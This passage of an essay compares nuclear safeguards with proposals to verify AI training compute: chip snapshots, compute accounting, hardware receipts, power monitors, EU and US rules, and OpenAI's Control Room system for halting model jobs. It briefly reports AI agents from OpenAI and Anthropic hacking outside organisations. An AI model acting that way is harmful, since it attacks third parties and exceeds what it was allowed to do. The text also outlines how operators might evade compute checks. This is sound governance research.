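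The agency thought more waste might provide the answer. An account published by the United Nations describes American satellite images of two structures missing from North Korea's initial report, both of a type normally used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had tried to disguise them, partly by planting trees. When the IAEA asked to visit, North Korea refused, saying they were military buildings. The agency then demanded a special inspection, the first time it had used that power to look for undeclared material. Its board endorsed the demand on 25 February 1993, but North Korea refused again. In December 1993, the IAEA reported that the inconsistencies were still unresolved and that its inspections of the declared sites had deteriorated too.

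The samples were enough to justify suspicion, but the next step required access to places that North Korea had not declared, and no laboratory result could force it to grant that access. The usual lesson, that the sampling succeeded and the failure was political, is true but slightly overstates what the samples could do.

 

*Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013) uses North Korea to compare ways of checking a reactor's plutonium. Inspectors can't measure the graphite or spent fuel if the country breaks with them first. While the reactor ran, detectors outside it would count the antineutrinos that fission emits. They would be accurate to about 15%, no better than the other methods, but inspectors would already have the data when the dispute began.

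### What 18,000 pages settled

Sixteen years later, during talks with the United States and four other countries, North Korea gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages of operating records from the Yongbyon reactor and separation plant, according to the State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008). The Arms Control Association reports that the records, handed over on 8 May 2008, included daily logs, production notes and receipts going back to 1986.

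The Washington Times (2008) gave the exact count as 18,822 pages and quoted the American envoy, Sung Kim, saying they "appear to be a complete set". Kim spoke less than a week after receiving them, when translation had barely begun. At that stage, reviewers could judge whether the logs covered all the years they should, but not whether the entries were true. Christian Today's *U.S. says North Korea documents date back to 1986* quotes a State Department statement that called the review an important first step in verifying the declaration.

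The same report gives an American estimate of about 50 kg for North Korea's total plutonium production. North Korea reportedly declared 37 kg. The 13 kg gap is more than one and a half significant quantities, but it could have an innocent explanation, since the reactor may have run less than outsiders assumed and some plutonium would have ended up in waste. Reviewers could have used the logs to add up the reactor's running time, much as Reistad and colleagues later did for JEEP II. If they did, they have not published the result, and Reistad and colleagues found that little was publicly known about the outcome.

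Judging by the public evidence, the documents showed only that North Korea had kept detailed records and was willing to hand over a set that looked complete. To resolve the contradiction of 1992, inspectors would have needed to compare the logs with the graphite at Yongbyon and with the waste, including whatever was in the two disputed buildings.

### South Africa's cooperation

South Africa, which had built a small nuclear arsenal and dismantled it, gave the IAEA far more help. In 1992 and 1993 it let inspectors read thousands of pages of records, which they used to calculate how much highly enriched uranium the country should have. The main obstacle, according to Göttsche, was that nobody knew exactly how much uranium-235 remained in the waste from enrichment. This made the expected stock uncertain by 526 kg of uranium-235 in either direction, or about 21 significant quantities. The measured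 stock differed from the expected one by less than a fifth of that, so in 1993 the IAEA found the declaration consistent with the records, though it could not strictly rule out that South Africa had made more. Inspectors stated that they had accounted for all of the highly enriched uranium only after several years of measuring the waste. South Africa is the strongest case of testing a declaration for both correctness and completeness, and the test took years even though the programme was small and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

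### Fitting the evidence together

Göttsche proposes that inspectors combine records, measurements and simulations in a single statistical analysis, rather than treat them as separate checks, and look for the production histories that fit all the evidence. Records would narrow the range of possible histories, and measurements would rule out any that could not have happened.

To illustrate this, Göttsche invents a country that declares a single run of a heavy-water reactor, ten years ago, which made plutonium unsuitable for weapons. The country has concealed an earlier run, thirty years ago, which made weapons-grade plutonium, and the waste from both is mixed together. A computer model calculates which isotopes the waste would contain. Working backwards from several of these isotopes, the analysis correctly identifies two runs, their dates and their amounts of irradiation. Using the country's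 truthful details about the later run makes the estimate for the concealed one more precise.

This goes further than the IAEA could in 1992, when it could tell from a single ratio that something was missing but not what. However, the example uses simulated waste, and real waste tanks are much less tidy. Göttsche quotes a National Academy of Sciences report that thorough sampling of the tanks is not practical. Wood and colleagues had also found that by-products of fuel-making and waste treatment at Hanford were only weakly related to the site's total production. Göttsche's analysis relies on the mix of isotopes rather than the quantity of waste, so this result doesn't rule it out, but it is a reason to test the analysis at a real site. Göttsche expected the methods to need at least another decade of development and found no sign that any country had used nuclear archaeology in its published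 declarations.

Inspectors would also have to verify how much material a country has used up or thrown away, which the graphite method can't do. Some uncertainty would always remain. For North Korea, Göttsche assumes a rough stock of 35 kg of plutonium and 750 kg of highly enriched uranium, with errors of 10% and 20%, which leaves an uncertainty of about seven warheads. The United States has made so much more material that even a small percentage error could equal hundreds of warheads. If it ever cut its arsenal to a few hundred, the error could be about as large as the arsenal itself.

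## 2023 to 2026: proposals to account for chips and operations

Nuclear archaeologists have to work with whatever evidence remains at an old reactor, but people who want to verify AI training can still decide what evidence a data centre should keep, and they have published several proposals since 2023. An early one, Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), cites the IAEA as a precedent and assumes a developer who would break the rules only if inspectors seemed unlikely to notice. Chinchilla is a language model that took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train.

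### Snapshots and training records

Under this design, each chip's firmware (its low-level control software) would copy part of the chip's memory at random times, perhaps once every ten days on average. During training, that memory holds some of the model's parameters, which change after every step. The developer would keep the copy, called a snapshot, and the chip would store a hash of it for inspectors to read later. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could prepare for it.

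Inspectors cannot tell from a hash alone how the developer trained the model. The developer would also keep a training record containing the settings, the data in the order the model received it, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model from various points in the run. For every hash that inspectors found on a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching record. Small runs would need records too, because nobody can tell from one snapshot how large a run it came from.

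Inspectors would then test whether the recorded training produces the parameters in the snapshot. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original run, so they would choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. They would train from the earlier checkpoint in each pair, using the recorded data, and check whether the result was close to the later one.

The training records would document a model roughly as the slug cards documented a slug, by showing what went in and how long it stayed. But DuPont kept the cards to run the piles well, while Shavit designed the training records for someone who suspects the developer of lying, possibly with help from government hackers. The design also needs a register of who owns every chip, because inspectors can't draw a fair sample from an incomplete list.

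### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors would confirm a chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. Checking every chip would be impractical, so Shavit calculated how many they would need to sample.

Suppose the limit on a training run is 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the EU's threshold, and a developer with 100,000 H100s trains a model to twice that. Only the second half of the run breaks the rule, so only snapshots from that half count as evidence. At peak speed, 314 chips could do the second half in a year. In any 30 days, about 95% of them would record at least one snapshot. A chip picked at random therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence, and for a sample of n chips:

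**chance of missing the run = (1 − 0.003)ⁿ**

For 771 chips a year this comes to 10%, so inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching the developer.

Shavit's assumption that chips run at peak speed makes the inspectors' task look harder than it is. At 40% utilisation the developer would need 785 chips instead of 314, so about 310 inspections would be enough. Inspectors who sample chips can therefore tolerate uncertainty about utilisation, the main source of error in later accounting methods.

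Shavit estimated that a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would need about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The comparison depends heavily on the guess of 1,000 chips per inspector, and the number of inspections rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed.

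Shavit presented this as a high-level design with unsolved problems. Nobody had a provably secure test for whether a training record was genuine, and researchers had already found ways to fool earlier tests. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and some chips would have to be exempt until inspectors could reliably tell those calculations from training.

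### From chips to chip-hours

In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, described a check based on chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done. After inspectors verified the register, the operator would show that too few chip-hours remained for a forbidden training run.

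Earlier researchers had used "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computation a cloud customer had consumed. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues used the term in a sense closer to nuclear accounting, to mean comparing the compute a cluster supplied with the uses its operator declared. They started from the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness, and divided completeness into accounting for all the work in known data centres and finding hidden ones. Compute accounting covers only the known data centres.

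Baker and colleagues would count chips rather than other things AI developers use because AI chips are fairly specialised and, in large numbers, take up a lot of space. Datasets and algorithms take up very little space. Electricity and water have many other uses, so tracking those would mean intruding on people who have nothing to do with AI.

The basic sum resembles a material balance:

**unexplained chip-hours = chip-hours used − chip-hours explained by verified work**

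The hours used are the easy part. Inspectors could put electricity meters on the servers and use seals and cameras to detect tampering, and Baker and colleagues think this needs no significant research. The hours explained are harder, because a developer declares a number of operations and someone has to convert it into hours. They describe three methods:

| Method | What inspectors measure | How they account for declared work | Main difficulty |
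|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Time the chips were active | Divide declared operations by peak speed and an assumed high utilisation | Knowing the best utilisation a developer could achieve |
| Energy | Electricity used, converted into operations | Multiply declared operations by an allowance for repeats | Operations per unit of energy vary with the work |
| Patterns | Time active, plus changes in power or data traffic | Count the hours whose pattern fits the declared work | An operator might imitate a pattern |

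All three are complicated because there is no simple way to tell from outside how fast a chip is computing. Utilisation can range from below 1% to about 90%. The energy a chip uses per operation depends on the number format, the amount of data it moves and its clock speed, among other things. Weather also affects throughput, which varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day when Meta trained Llama 3.

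*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a simpler account for cloud companies. They would calculate the operations in each customer's jobs by multiplying peak speed, utilisation, active seconds and number of chips, then check the total against the chip-hours billed. They would report the results twice a year to the US Commerce Department's export-control bureau or to accredited auditors. The bill is a useful check because a customer has reason to dispute charges for hours it didn't use, much as Los Alamos had reason to complain when plutonium shipments seemed short. But a customer could split a job between several cloud companies, so the companies would have to share information.

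### Ten thousand chips for ninety days

The number of operations that a set of chips performs depends on utilisation. Ten thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. At 40% utilisation they do 3.1 × 10²⁵, and at 50% they do 3.9 × 10²⁵. The difference of 7.8 × 10²⁴ is more than three-quarters of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold.

The chips run for 21.6 million chip-hours in that time. If they work at 40% and the developer honestly declares 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations, an inspector who assumes 50% will calculate that the work needed only 17.3 million chip-hours and will find a fifth of the hours unexplained. If the chips instead work at 50% and the developer declares the same number of operations, an inspector who assumes 40% will find nothing wrong, although the declaration omits 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

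A cautious inspector would therefore assume a high utilisation, which would cause false alarms about honest developers. Baker and colleagues suggest using the highest utilisation that developers can achieve in practice, and helping less efficient developers to reach it. They acknowledge that such help between rival states would be a transfer of technology.

Savannah River's production equation failed when the fuel changed, and an inspector's figure for the best utilisation could fail in a similar way. The figure would come from past workloads, and a developer might find a faster way to run a new one. Baker and colleagues point out that a faster method could also alter the chips' power pattern, which is a good reason to combine the chip-hours and pattern methods.

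The same percentage error also amounts to more operations in a larger data centre, as it amounted to more plutonium at Hanford when production grew. With 100,000 chips, the difference between 40% and 50% would be 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly eight times the threshold.

### Operations the chips repeat

Even a perfect count of operations would often exceed the declared total, because chips repeat some calculations during training to save memory. For example, an operator might declare 10²⁵ operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, a third of which were repeats.

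An inspector using the energy method has to decide how much repetition to allow. Allowing a factor of 1.5 would make this account balance, and allowing less would cast suspicion on an honest operator. But an operator who claimed a factor of 1.5 and repeated nothing could use 5 × 10²⁴ operations for something else.

The rule of thumb that training takes six operations per parameter per token gives a rough test of such a claim. Two of the six are for the forward pass, so repeating the whole pass once would raise the total to eight, an increase of a third. An operator who claimed an increase of a half would have to explain what else the chips had repeated.

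Baker and colleagues propose that the two sides agree on a maximum ratio in advance. Banning repeats would be the simplest rule, but it would make training substantially less efficient. Inference (running a finished model) normally involves no such repeats, so the energy method suits it better.

### Re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors also have to check that the declared work is real, because otherwise a developer could invent work to explain any number of chip-hours. Shavit proposed re-running samples of training work. Baker and colleagues extend this idea to inference, where inspectors would repeat a random selection of prompts, and to other programs such as physics simulations.

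Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the statistics. If a share p of the declared pieces of work is false, and a check always exposes a false piece, then:

**chance of finding at least one in n checks = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

After 300 checks without a failure, an inspector can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the work is false. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 checks. The number of checks is the same for a data centre of any size, so the amount of work that could still be false grows with its size. In the example of 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, 1% is 3.1 × 10²³ operations, about what OpenAI used to train GPT-3.

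Re-running a fixed number of the intervals between checkpoints takes less time if the checkpoints are closer together. Suppose inspectors have 100 chips of their own, also working at 40% utilisation. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints during the 90-day run, re-running 300 intervals would take about 270 days. With 100,000 checkpoints, it would take 27 days. But Shavit notes that a single checkpoint may need terabytes of storage, so 100,000 of them could fill 100,000 terabytes or more.

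A successful re-run shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the program was an honest use of the chips, since a developer might pad it with needless operations or declare the same job twice. Duplicates should be fairly easy to find, but Baker and colleagues expect padding to be the hardest form of exaggeration to detect. They list many further tests, such as requiring random starting values for the model and a random order for its training data. Experiments on these tests have been limited, and someone may find a new way around them.

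### Receipts from the chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, April 2025) proposed recording the operations at the chip itself. Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler processor that would monitor the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. Any attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret key that the processor used to sign its records.

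For each piece of work, the processor would issue a signed "receipt" showing the input data, the output and the number of operations. Receipts can be added together, so if three chips contribute 2 × 10²⁰, 3 × 10²⁰ and 4 × 10²⁰ operations to one result, the combined receipt shows 9 × 10²⁰. The developer could disclose only that the total was below 10²¹. Inspectors could follow the receipts for a finished model back to its random starting values. The batch histories that Hanford agreed to send Los Alamos in 1945 served a similar purpose.

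Receipts could also help a developer prove that it had not carried out a large training run. It would produce receipts for everything its chips did, none of them contributing to such a run. Petrie and colleagues write that the operations on these receipts should add up to the data centre's total capacity. Taken literally, that can't happen, because chips working at 40% utilisation perform only 40% of the operations they are capable of. The receipts would also have to show how long each job occupied each chip. The processor could at least confirm when a chip was idle or offline.

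With receipts, inspectors would no longer have to guess the utilisation, but they would have to trust the processor and its enclosure completely. Petrie and colleagues call their descriptions rough sketches and are not sure that every mechanism is feasible. They also expect early versions to still need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of where the chips are.

### When the same calculation gives different answers

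Re-running work is a poor test if an honest developer's result can't be reproduced, and AI chips often give slightly different answers to the same calculation. The main cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which the chip adds the numbers. A chip that splits a sum into many parts may add them in a different order each time. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant figures and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 is lost in rounding and the answer is 1,000. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

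Shavit proposed accepting a result that is close enough. This is workable, but a tolerance wide enough for the variation in honest runs might also hide some dishonest work, just as measurement error can hide a small theft of plutonium. Baker and colleagues would remove the variation instead. They identify six sources of variation in inference and a remedy for each, such as recording the random numbers a program used, or calculating with whole numbers, which give the same total in any order. Google DeepMind had already trained its first Gemini model on fully repeatable infrastructure, so exact repetition is possible in large-scale training too, at least on Google's own chips.

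Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, went further, arguing that most of the apparent randomness is predictable. An inspector can reproduce the original rounding in a software simulation if they know the chip type, the model's exact parameters, the software versions, how the developer divided the work between chips, and how many requests each batch contained. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal operation, so the developer would have little extra to record. Cankaya demonstrated the method on Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model.

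That largely answers the objection for inference, though the simulator is an unoptimised proof of concept and leading models are far larger. The evidence on training is more limited. In some experiments, the random variation between repeated runs was small compared with the signs of cheating.

### Checking work without seeing it

Developers have good reasons to keep their parameters, data and code from a rival government, and the records needed for a re-run contain all three. Under Shavit's design, the developer would at first hand over only hashes of the files. Later it would load the files themselves onto a "trusted cluster", a small set of chips with no outside connection that both sides had checked. The inspectors would learn only whether the files matched the hashes and passed the tests.

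Both sides would have to trust the same hardware, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Cankaya agrees, noting that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic measuring equipment that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

The working paper therefore proposes separate computers for the developer, the inspectors and a third party. All three computers would be inside the developer's building and examine the same sample of work, and no result would leave unless all three agreed. The sample would come from the data centre's network traffic. Monitoring devices would hash everything that passed in and out, and the inspectors would receive only the hashes. The inspectors could then ask the developer to produce the data behind any hash. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)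 describes how to build such a monitor so that neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

Developers may eventually also be able to use "zero-knowledge proofs" to show that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. So far these proofs are very slow to produce. Cankaya reports that one system took 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The same chip could do the pass itself, which needs about 5 × 10¹³ operations, in less than a second.

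Inspectors can re-run a user's prompt only if someone has kept it, and some AI companies offer customers a service that stores nothing. Baker and colleagues estimate that storage would cost about 0.01% as much as inference, so the obstacle is privacy rather than money. Companies could keep prompts for only a few days, or let large customers store their own. They could also exempt small customers, but that would leave part of the account unverified.

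### Experiments and readiness in 2026

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a version of the pattern method on a GPU, the most common type of AI chip. A coil around the supply cable recorded 23.4 hours of electric current while the chip was idle, training or running inference. Kimpson gave the monitor only recordings of declared work, then hid 188 episodes of training among declared inference. The monitor detected every one, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

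This is an impressive result for a single chip, but at the same rate, monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could perhaps ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off many monitors at once.

The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of the declared work. When the recordings left out idle time, its alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle, which anyone would notice. But if the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, the monitor could miss later training without raising any alarm on the declared work. At PUREX, too, the most damaging errors came from a faulty reference figure that looked normal to the people using it.

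Other work suggests that inspectors need to re-run declared work as well as read power draw. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates the most hidden work an inspector could miss if they knew only the power draw and the number format. That maximum would fall by about 70% if the inspector could also re-run the declared work and measure the energy it used.

The designers of these methods do not consider them ready. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority needed years of research, though physical access to data centres could often make up for missing technology. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified, but expected that states could get around the technical methods until research had progressed substantially. The main problems they listed included estimating a workload's best utilisation and its power pattern. Petrie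 and colleagues were confident that some version of their processor was feasible and wanted development to start as soon as possible. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) described the people building verification technology in August 2026 as a small group of engineers.

Cankaya also doubts that a total would be enough, even if inspectors could verify it. Inspectors can learn little from a count of operations about what a model can do or how people use it, so the working paper aims to identify every piece of work. This is a fair criticism of compute limits as a policy, but an inspector enforcing only a limit on training compute still needs the total.

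By November 2026 some researchers were proposing accounts that companies could start to keep themselves. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their compute between AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the figures. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the ledger that would support such a report, in which a company would record the chip-hours of every job. They consider the basic version too weak to verify a slowdown in AI development, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat.

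An error of 6% would be tolerable for their purpose. In their example, a company spends 66% of its compute on making AI more capable before a slowdown and 20% under it, and auditors could hardly confuse the two. The same error would be less acceptable for enforcing a limit on single training runs. If 100,000 chips worked for 90 days at 40% utilisation, 6% of their operations would be 1.9 × 10²⁵, nearly twice the EU's threshold.

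In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concluded on 1 December that the technical tools were still not ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites to confirm that the centres stayed shut.

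## 2024 to 2026: what AI developers declare

Compute accounting can test a declaration, but few laws yet require developers to declare their total compute. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. California and New York use training compute mainly to decide which developers and models their laws cover.

### Notifying the European Commission

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Erben and colleagues explain that the developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025.

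Erben and colleagues proposed that developers give notice when they commit resources to pre-training, the first and traditionally the largest stage of training. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose models similarly ask developers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. The first figure is therefore a forecast, as the input figures at PUREX were until the 1970s. It will be wrong if the developer trains for longer than planned or adds a stage later.

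The guidelines count computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the computation used to generate data that a developer could reuse for other models. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate reusable data for it with an older model. The developer has to notify under the Commission's guidelines, which put the total at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but would not have to under the narrower count of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

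Developers can estimate the total from their chips, from the model's parameters and tokens, or in some other way, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. On a total of 4 × 10²⁵, that allows an error of 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is more than the threshold. A developer who reports 7.6 × 10²⁴ is below the threshold even if the true figure is 30% higher, but one who reports 9 × 10²⁴ could have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

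The chip-based and parameter-based estimates typically differ by a factor of 1.4, which can exceed this margin. Suppose one method gives 1.0 × 10²⁵, the other gives 1.4 × 10²⁵, and one of them is exactly right. Because the error is measured as a share of the reported amount, the rule allows slightly more overstatement than understatement. A developer who reports the higher figure when the lower is true is off by 29%, which is acceptable, but one who reports the lower figure when the higher is true is off by 40%, which is not.

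The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption, and to give it to the Commission on request. An official with the compute and energy figures could try the kind of test that von Hippel ran on Hanford's plutonium and heat. A developer who reported the true energy but only half the compute would seem to have unusually inefficient chips. However, the Act lets a developer who does not know the energy consumption estimate it from the computing resources used, and an estimate made that way can't be used to check the compute figure.

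### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model through its programming interface or source code, and restrict its sale. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Act's provisions on these evaluations do not mention inspecting chips, electricity meters or data centres, so officials can request a training log but have no explicit right to check it against the machines on site.

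The first known use of the powers had little to do with compute. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission's AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the Commission's Henna Virkkunen as saying the requests addressed issues such as security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and judged them insufficient.

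Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission was still assessing the companies' replies on 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, and formal investigations could open that month. The episode suggests that officials will press a developer for more information than it volunteers, but no public case has yet shown how they would test a compute figure.

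### The American thresholds

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which reinforces whatever scored well when the model attempted tasks. The European threshold counts only floating-point operations, but California's also counts integer operations, so a developer could not stay under it by training with whole numbers.

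New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same threshold and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both states place heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a Future of Privacy Forum analysis, notes that revenue matters only for the "large" category, so a small company that trains a large enough model is still a frontier developer.

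Neither law requires a developer to report the number of operations. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California and New York laws, and a third in Illinois, as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The developer counts the operations itself to find out whether the law applies. If it concludes that its largest model used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, it need not file anything, and the state may never learn that there was a figure to check.

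California may go further. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight. By then SB 53 had shown another limit. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover OpenAI's hacking incident.

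Three bills before the US Congress would give federal officials more power over frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes no explicit right to see training records in any of them. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would come closest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Training compute is such an input, and officials could hardly enforce a limit on it without seeing training records. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

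The other two bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, rely on independent organisations to do the testing. The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Neither arrangement would necessarily produce a verified count of the operations used to train a model, because an auditor can test a finished model for dangerous behaviour without knowing that number.

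The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* argues that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification. It describes a scheme in which a developer would notify a government before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would confirm the notification before granting access. This would add a second party with its own records, but only when the developer rents its chips.

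### The records a laboratory keeps

Like DuPont at Hanford, an AI developer needs detailed records to run its own operation. Many jobs compete for the same chips, and someone has to know which job is running where. The closest matches are:

| Hanford record | Record in an AI laboratory | What an auditor could compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Charging and discharging schedule | Job schedule | Chip allocations |
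| A slug's position and time in the pile | The chips each job used, and for how long | A cloud company's bill, if the developer rents |
| Power readings | Training log, with speed and interruptions | Saved copies of the model |
| Warming of the cooling water | Electricity use | The power company's bill |

An illustrative job log by Dean and Larsen lists a research job that used 96,000 hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, with its user, model and data. If those chips were only as fast as an H100 and worked at 40% utilisation, the job would have performed 1.4 × 10²³ operations. About 72 such jobs would bring a model to the European threshold. An auditor could add up the entries for a model if the log listed every job under the right name.

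Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to try this. Its 2024 model card gives 30.84 million H100 hours for the training. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Erben and colleagues' two estimates of the total, 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 4.06 × 10²⁵, imply that the chips worked at 34% to 37% of peak. Meta's paper on the model reports 38% to 43%. The small shortfall is easy to explain, because the same paper records 466 interruptions in one 54-day period, and chips waiting for a restart still add to the total hours.

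This is a real cross-check, since a false number of hours would have produced an implausible utilisation. But all the figures came from Meta, which had already decided to release the model's parameters. Developers who keep their models private rarely publish this much. Erben and colleagues found that, among developers of the newer "reasoning" models, only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or compute allocation.

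An electricity bill is a useful check on a developer's declaration because another company issues it. If Llama's chips had drawn their rated 700 watts throughout, 30.84 million chip-hours would have taken about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other equipment. A power company would notice if a developer declared a tenth of that. But the bill usually covers a whole building and can't show which model the chips were training.

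### Central control of jobs at OpenAI

OpenAI has begun to track many of its research jobs centrally. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The system, which OpenAI explains in more detail in *Control Room*, connects every research job that runs a model to produce output, including evaluation, data processing and the practice attempts that models make during reinforcement learning.

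凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes what happens when a monitoring system finds a problem with a job. The monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. The refusal can be delayed by up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions for a short time. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the service is restored.

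An accounting system could use the same default. If chips ran nothing without an entry in a central register, a developer's staff could not keep a job out of the accounts by failing to record it. But as OpenAI describes Control Room, pre-training does not need to request output in this way, so the largest single block of computation may not pass through the system. OpenAI also built it to stop jobs quickly, which requires knowing what is running but not how many operations each job has performed.

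Internal records could also support claims that outsiders currently cannot check. OpenAI reports that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026. Its job records should show the pause, but its electricity bill might not, because the company could have used the same chips for other work.

In September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a regulator adopted this proposal, each such run would have a file that an auditor could compare with the job log. The paper's guidelines cover safeguards, working practices and incident investigation rather than compute.

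Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further towards an account. The company published a snapshot of how it allocates its compute, and plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor such figures. Their access to internal systems and data would be comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. None of the laws above clearly guarantees an official that much access, but Anthropic is offering it voluntarily and could withdraw it.

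### Estimates from outside

When developers don't publish a figure, outsiders estimate one. The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group whose director, Jaime Sevilla, co-wrote the study by Erben and colleagues. Epoch uses the same two formulas when it can find the inputs. For example, OpenAI never disclosed how it trained GPT-4, but according to unofficial reports, it used about 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at roughly a third of their peak speed. Those figures give about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

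When even reports of this kind are missing, Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It finds how scores rise with compute among models whose compute is known, then reads off the amount that matches the new model's scores. This assumes that the new model's developer uses compute about as efficiently as the others did. If the developer has found a method that needs only a third of the compute, the estimate will be three times the true figure.

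Epoch grades the estimates in its database as "confident", "likely" or "speculative", meaning that the true value is probably within a factor of about 3, 10 or 30 respectively. Even a confident estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ would have a probable range of 0.7 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁵, which includes the European threshold.

Spending figures are a poor substitute for declarations of training compute, because a company could double the size of a 10²⁶-operation run without the change standing out in its accounts. Epoch's Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million H100 hours at 40% utilisation. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it costs $139 million, or 1.4% of the quarter's spending.

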